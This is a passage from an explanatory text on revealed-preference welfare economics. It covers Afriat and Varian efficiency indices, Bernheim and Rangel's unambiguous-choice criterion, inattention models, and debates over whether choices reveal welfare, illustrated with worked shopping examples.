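On the first day, (2, 5) cost 90% of what Ana spent. On the second, (3, 4) cost 11/12 of what she spent, or about 92%. Any $e$ below 11/12 removes the link from (2, 5) to (3, 4) and breaks the cycle. Her index is therefore 11/12, and her choices look like those of someone who wastes up to about 8% of her money.

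Afriat's index shrinks all the budgets by the same proportion, even if only one purchase causes the inconsistency. In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (1990), Varian gives each purchase its own index. His algorithm finds the purchase in each cycle whose budget needs the least shrinking, shrinks that budget, and repeats until no cycles remain. In Ana's case it shrinks only the second budget, which preserves more of her rankings. The bundle (2, 5.5) would have cost 9.5 on the first day, when she spent 10 on (3, 4), so Varian's method still ranks it below (3, 4). Afriat's method loses this ranking because it shrinks the budget of 10 to about 9.17.

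Varian applied his indices to data from 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital in New York, who earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, milk and admission to a dance. Over seven weeks, the experimenters halved and doubled the prices of different groups of goods. Nine patients violated GARP, but most of the violations were tiny. Of all the weekly bundles, only 14 were less than fully efficient. Five of those were below 95%, a threshold that Varian chose "perhaps for sentimental reasons", and the lowest was 81%.

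These numbers are encouraging for the theory of utility maximisation but less helpful to the planner, who needs rankings. Both methods keep the ranking of (3, 4) above (2, 5) and drop the reverse only because 8% is less than 10%, which is weak evidence that the second purchase was the mistake. A method that Varian credits to Houtman and Maks instead discards as few purchases as possible. It could discard either of Ana's purchases, and the planner would reach opposite conclusions depending on which one was discarded.

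Tolerating inconsistency also reduces the number of rankings we can infer for people whose choices were consistent. A utility function fits at level $e$ if it gives the shopper's purchase at least as much utility as anything that cost no more than $e$ times what she spent. More functions fit when $e$ is lower, so fewer rankings hold for all of them.

If we allow for mistakes of 5%, we can no longer prove that the rationing scheme that gave person A (4, 0) and person B (4, 5) was inefficient. The proof relied on A's ration costing exactly as much as her purchase of (1, 6), and on B's ration costing 45 when he spent 46.5. With the allowance, neither comparison counts. The only one left is between A's purchase of (6, 1) and her ration, and it excludes no prices because (6, 1) has more of both goods. Prices of (1, 1) now support both rations, so they are possibly efficient, although without the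 allowance they provably wasted at least 12% of the goods.

A may be as careless as Ana, because she has just two recorded purchases and her budgets gave her little opportunity to contradict herself. If the planner made the allowance only for people who are inconsistent, he could overlook her.

### When choices conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, which appeared in a journal in 2009, don't try to work out which choice was the mistake. They keep only the rankings that no choice contradicts. A choice situation $(S, d)$ consists of a set of options $S$ and a condition $d$, which is some feature of the situation that may affect what a person does but that a planner would regard as irrelevant. Examples are the order of the options, the default, and the time at which the person chooses. If $C(S, d)$ is the set of options the person is willing to choose, then

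$$x \mathrel{P^*} y \quad\text{if}\quad y \notin C(S, d) \text{ for every } (S, d) \text{ with } x \text{ and } y \text{ in } S.$$

x is *unambiguously chosen* over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Ana chose each of (3, 4) and (2, 5) when the other was available, so the criterion doesn't rank them.

The relation can't contain a cycle, however erratic the person's choices are. Suppose she unambiguously chose a over b, b over c, and c over a. If we offered her all three, she couldn't choose b because a is there, c because b is there, or a because c is there. She has to choose one of them, so the cycle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also show that any criterion that ranks more pairs will sometimes rank a person's own choice below another option she had.

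Ana's purchases don't rank (1, 9) and (3, 4) either, but that is because she could never afford (1, 9), and one more purchase might rank them. No further purchase can rank (3, 4) and (2, 5) under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, because she has already chosen each over the other. When data are scarce, new observations exclude some utility functions and so can only add rankings. Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, new choices can only remove rankings, because each may contradict an earlier choice.

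Their criterion also needs far more information than a planner has. Person A never had the chance to buy (3.5, 3.5), so she never chose either (4, 0) or (3.5, 3.5) when both were available. The argument about circles has the same weakness, because it depends on what someone would choose from every finite set of options. Bernheim and Rangel assume that an economist has a theory that predicts these choices. A planner with a short list of purchases would need such a theory to apply the criterion.

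For groups, Bernheim and Rangel replace preference with unambiguous choice. An allocation is a *weak generalised Pareto optimum* if there is no feasible alternative that everyone unambiguously chooses over it. It is a *strict* optimum if there is also no feasible alternative that at least one person unambiguously chooses over it and that everyone else is willing to choose whenever they would choose the original.

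For example, suppose that Gita's valuation of fuel depends on a number she hears before shopping. She values a unit of fuel at 1 unit of food after hearing a low number and at 3 after a high one. Hugh always values it at 2. A trade is an unambiguous improvement for Gita only if she gains at both of her valuations, and therefore at their average of 2. Hugh also values fuel at 2, so any such trade makes him worse off. Every division of their goods is therefore a weak generalised Pareto optimum. If Gita always heard the high number, both could gain by trading 2.5 units of her food for a unit of his fuel.

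If Hugh valued a unit of fuel at 4 units of food, he could give Gita 3.5 units of food for one, and both would be better off whichever number she heard. Inconsistency makes improvements harder to find, but the planner can still recommend some. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion gets closer to the usual one as people's choices get closer to maximising a continuous utility function. For the hospital patients, it should make little difference which criterion we use.

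They also prove that competitive markets lead to weak generalised Pareto optima almost regardless of how people choose, provided that firms maximise profits and every choice counts. The argument resembles the one for Hicks's test but uses unambiguous choice in place of preference.

The theorem is less impressive than it sounds, because one person who chooses completely at random makes every allocation a weak optimum. He does not unambiguously choose any alternative over another, so no alternative has everyone's support. He therefore prevents the planner from proving that any allocation is worse for everyone, whereas one inconsistent person let her prove anything when she considered all fitting utility functions. The strict definition is more useful here, because she can leave his bundle unchanged and look for improvements for the others.

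Some older welfare tests also work without well-behaved preferences. Schlee and Khan (2020), in *Money-Metrics in Applied Welfare Analysis*, fix a list of prices and calculate the least each person would have to spend to get something better than what they have. If the goods in another allocation are worth less at those prices than the sum of these amounts, no redistribution of them can make everybody better off. This holds even if preferences are incomplete or form cycles. Schlee and Khan connect their approach to Bernheim and Rangel's.

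### Options nobody noticed

Revealed preference assumes that a shopper rejected every affordable bundle she didn't buy. If she never noticed some of those bundles, the rankings inferred from her choices are unreliable, even if the choices are consistent.

In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) study someone who picks the best of the options she notices. They assume that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. Suppose she picks muesli, but would have picked something else if bran hadn't been available. Then she must have noticed the bran, since removing it would have changed her choice. She still picked muesli, so she prefers it to bran.

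In their example, this method and Bernheim and Rangel's criterion give opposite answers. A supermarket sells up to four products, here called muesli, bran, flakes and granola, in two aisles that hold two products each. Muesli and bran can't share an aisle because their boxes are too big. Bran and flakes always go in the first aisle, and granola goes there only if space is left once everything else is in place. A customer likes granola best, followed by muesli, flakes and bran, but visits only the first aisle.

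| On sale | In the first aisle | She buys |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Bran, flakes | Flakes |
| Muesli, flakes, granola | Muesli, flakes | Muesli |
| Muesli, granola | Muesli, granola | Granola |
| Muesli, bran | Bran | Bran |

When bran is in stock, muesli is in the second aisle, so the shopper never buys muesli when she could have had bran. She sometimes buys bran when muesli is also in stock. By Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, bran is therefore better for her than muesli. But removing bran from the full range changes her choice from flakes to muesli, which shows that she prefers flakes to bran. Removing flakes as well changes her choice from muesli to granola, which shows that she prefers muesli to flakes. She therefore prefers muesli to bran, the opposite of the criterion's ranking.

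Bernheim and Rangel would address this by disregarding choices by people who were wrong about their options, if there is evidence of the error from outside the choices themselves. Suppose someone chooses differently when part of the information is in writing, and we learn that the room was dark. We would then go by what she chose when she heard the descriptions. Similarly, when American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, they have missed the traffic coming from the right, so we wouldn't treat that choice as evidence of what they want. In the supermarket, the planner could disregard every choice made when muesli was in the second aisle. But the customer didn't compare muesli with bran in any of the remaining choices, so removing the wrong ranking would leave the planner with no ranking of the two.

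The inattention model gets the right answer here because its assumption about attention is correct. But as Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge, if someone's choices are perfectly consistent, the model reveals nothing about her preferences, since she may have noticed only the things she chose.

Freer and Nosratabadi (2024), in *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, measured how much less choices reveal when people may not consider every option. Their experiment had 45 possible comparisons between options. Under the usual assumption that people consider everything, choices revealed an average of 63% of the comparisons. Under the best of four well-known models in which people first narrow down their options, including the one in *Revealed Attention*, choices revealed 2%, or about one comparison per person. Adding the assumption that people always consider at least two options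 raised the figure to roughly 20%. At 2%, a planner would have almost no chance of finding a ranking for every member of a group.

Inattention can also change how much people lose when they clearly do lose. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) considers people who ignore a product if its price is above a personal limit. Suppose that two thirds of people buy it at $1, one third at $2 and nobody at $3. If the price rises from $1 to $2, how much do the third of people who stop buying lose?

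If everyone pays attention, those who stop buying must value the product at between $1 and $2, so each of them loses less than $1. But the same purchases could occur if everyone valued the product at $3 or more and differed only in their limits. In that case, each person who stops buying loses at least $2, which is more than the price increase. Those who keep buying lose $1 either way. Averaged over everyone, the loss is $0.50 if people pay attention (with valuations spread evenly) and at least $1 if they don't pay attention.

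Nobody gains from the higher price under either explanation, so a claim about who is worse off doesn't depend on which is correct. The result of a compensation test might, because it depends on the amounts. Patel admits that a drawback of the method is that it estimates one person's loss partly from what other people buy.

### Choosing for other reasons

Even if Ana's choices are consistent and she considers all her options, she may choose for reasons that have nothing to do with her own welfare. Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) supports this point by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you ill, your concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture makes you better off. If it doesn't affect how you feel, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your concern is commitment. Acting on commitment may leave you worse off than doing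 nothing, and you may know that when you choose.

Suppose Ana bought (3, 4) rather than the cheaper (2, 5) because she thought it wrong to take a fifth unit of fuel during a shortage. She would have been warmer and happier with (2, 5). Her purchase shows which bundle she would choose, but not which is better for her.

Someone who acts on commitment can still satisfy GARP if she always follows the same principles, so no test of her purchases will detect the problem. The theorems about utility functions remain true of her, but "Ana's utility is higher with x" no longer implies "Ana is better off with x". Sen concludes that one ranking can't describe a person's interests, values and choices all at once, and suggests that we also need rankings of rankings. Ana might act on one ranking while wishing that she acted on another, and her purchases can show the planner at most the one she acts on.

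Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), argues that choices don't even reveal preferences unless we know what the person believes. His example is Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. Romeo doesn't prefer death to a life with Juliet, although that life was one of his options. Similarly, if Ana buys a sack of damp wood that she thinks is dry, her purchase shows how much she wants dry wood.

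This objection applies at an earlier step than Sen's. The planner records that Ana chose the bundle (3, 4), but Ana thought she was choosing a different bundle. Even if she cares only about her own comfort, the utility function that fits her purchases may be wrong for the bundles she actually gets.

Observing more purchases won't necessarily help, because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same choices. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) gives an example of how little a planner may know. Suppose one treatment works for 60% of patients and another for 70%. At least 30% of patients must then do well with either treatment, and every patient might do well with at least one. So if patients choose for themselves, the share who do well could be anywhere from 30%, if they choose as badly as possible,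 to 100%, if they choose perfectly. Prescribing the better treatment to everyone would help 70%. The planner can't tell whether patients should choose for themselves without knowing how well they choose.

### When people care what others get

Ana may also care about what Ben gets. Suppose her utility from an allocation is

$$U(x_A, x_B) = u(x_A) + g(x_B),$$

where $u$ depends on her own bundle and $g$ on Ben's. When she goes shopping, her purchases don't change what Ben has, so $g(x_B)$ is the same for all the bundles she can afford. It has no effect on what she buys. If $u$ explains her purchases, so does $u$ plus any $g$ whatsoever, and no amount of data on her shopping will narrow it down.

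This can overturn the first example of an allocation that was worse for everyone. In x, Ana had (3, 4) and Ben had (2, 5). In y, Ana had (5, 1) and Ben had (4, 2). Suppose that Ana's $u$ is the smaller of $2z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 + 2z_2$, and that $g$ is twice Ben's food, because she worries that he doesn't eat enough. Then her utility is 10 + 4 = 14 in x and 7 + 8 = 15 in y. She prefers y, although she and Ben each prefer their own share in x to their own share in y.

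The planner divided the question about the group into separate questions about individuals, and some kinds of concern for others undermine that step. If Ana simply wants Ben to be happy by his own standards, x is still better for her, because both of them prefer their own bundles in x. But envy causes problems, and so does caring about particular things that others have, as parents do when they want their children to eat vegetables. The problem is worse if Ben's goods affect what Ana wants for herself. If she wants a car only because he has one, her purchases from before he bought it no longer show what she wants.

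Goodwill causes a different problem for claims that an allocation is efficient. Each of 100 rich people might be willing to pay 2p for a poor stranger to have £1 more. None of them would give anything, because giving £1 costs £1 and is worth only 2p to the giver. But if all of them gave £1, the stranger would have £100 more, which is worth £2 to each of them, so everybody would gain. Their purchases would be the same if they didn't care about the stranger, but then taking their money would make them worse off.

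Bernheim and Rangel's definition can cover such concerns because its options are whole social outcomes, so what Ben gets can be part of what Ana chooses. But people rarely choose between whole allocations, so the evidence would have to come from donations, votes or experiments in which people divide money between themselves and others.

### Is choice evidence of welfare, or the same thing?

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reject much of this criticism in a 2008 essay, *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They argue that economic theories are about choices and should be judged by evidence about choices, while brain scans and reports of happiness belong to a different subject. On their view, when economists call x better for someone than y, they mean that she would choose x over y, not that x would make her happier. They also hold that it isn't an economist's job to act as her therapist.

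If we accept this definition, commitment is no longer an objection, because Ana chose (3, 4) and it is therefore better for her in the only sense economists intend. Bernheim and Rangel similarly argue that choices should guide policy "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim adds that the alternatives, inferring well-being from choices or measuring it directly, have serious conceptual problems of their own.

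The definition makes the planner's claim weaker and therefore easier to defend. "Everyone is worse off with y" now means "everyone would choose their share of x over their share of y". There are still good reasons to care about that, such as respect for people's decisions, but it doesn't establish whether a reform will leave people cold or hungry. The definition also doesn't help with concern for others. Even if welfare is defined by choice, we know only that Ana would choose (3, 4) over (5, 1) for herself. We don't know whether she would choose allocation x over allocation y, which include other people's shares.

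Hausman thinks that choices are evidence of welfare, and that other evidence can outweigh them. Choices are good evidence when people mostly have their own interests in mind, know what they are getting and are good at judging what suits them. These conditions seem to hold most of the time for Ana's weekly food and fuel. They are less likely to hold for a pension or a complicated medical treatment, because people choose these once and can't learn from experience. Bernheim and Rangel accept a limited version of the same idea, since they are willing to disregard choices by people who misunderstood their options, but they would never let other evidence replace choices altogether.

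If choices are fallible evidence of welfare, a claim about everyone is much harder to support than a claim about one person. Suppose the planner has a ranking for each of 100 people, and each ranking has a 99% chance of being right about that person's welfare. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%. If the errors have a common cause, that chance may be much higher, but a single mistake can affect many people at once. For example, when all 100 people buy damp wood from the same dishonest merchant, the planner can misjudge the welfare of every one of them even though their choices agree.
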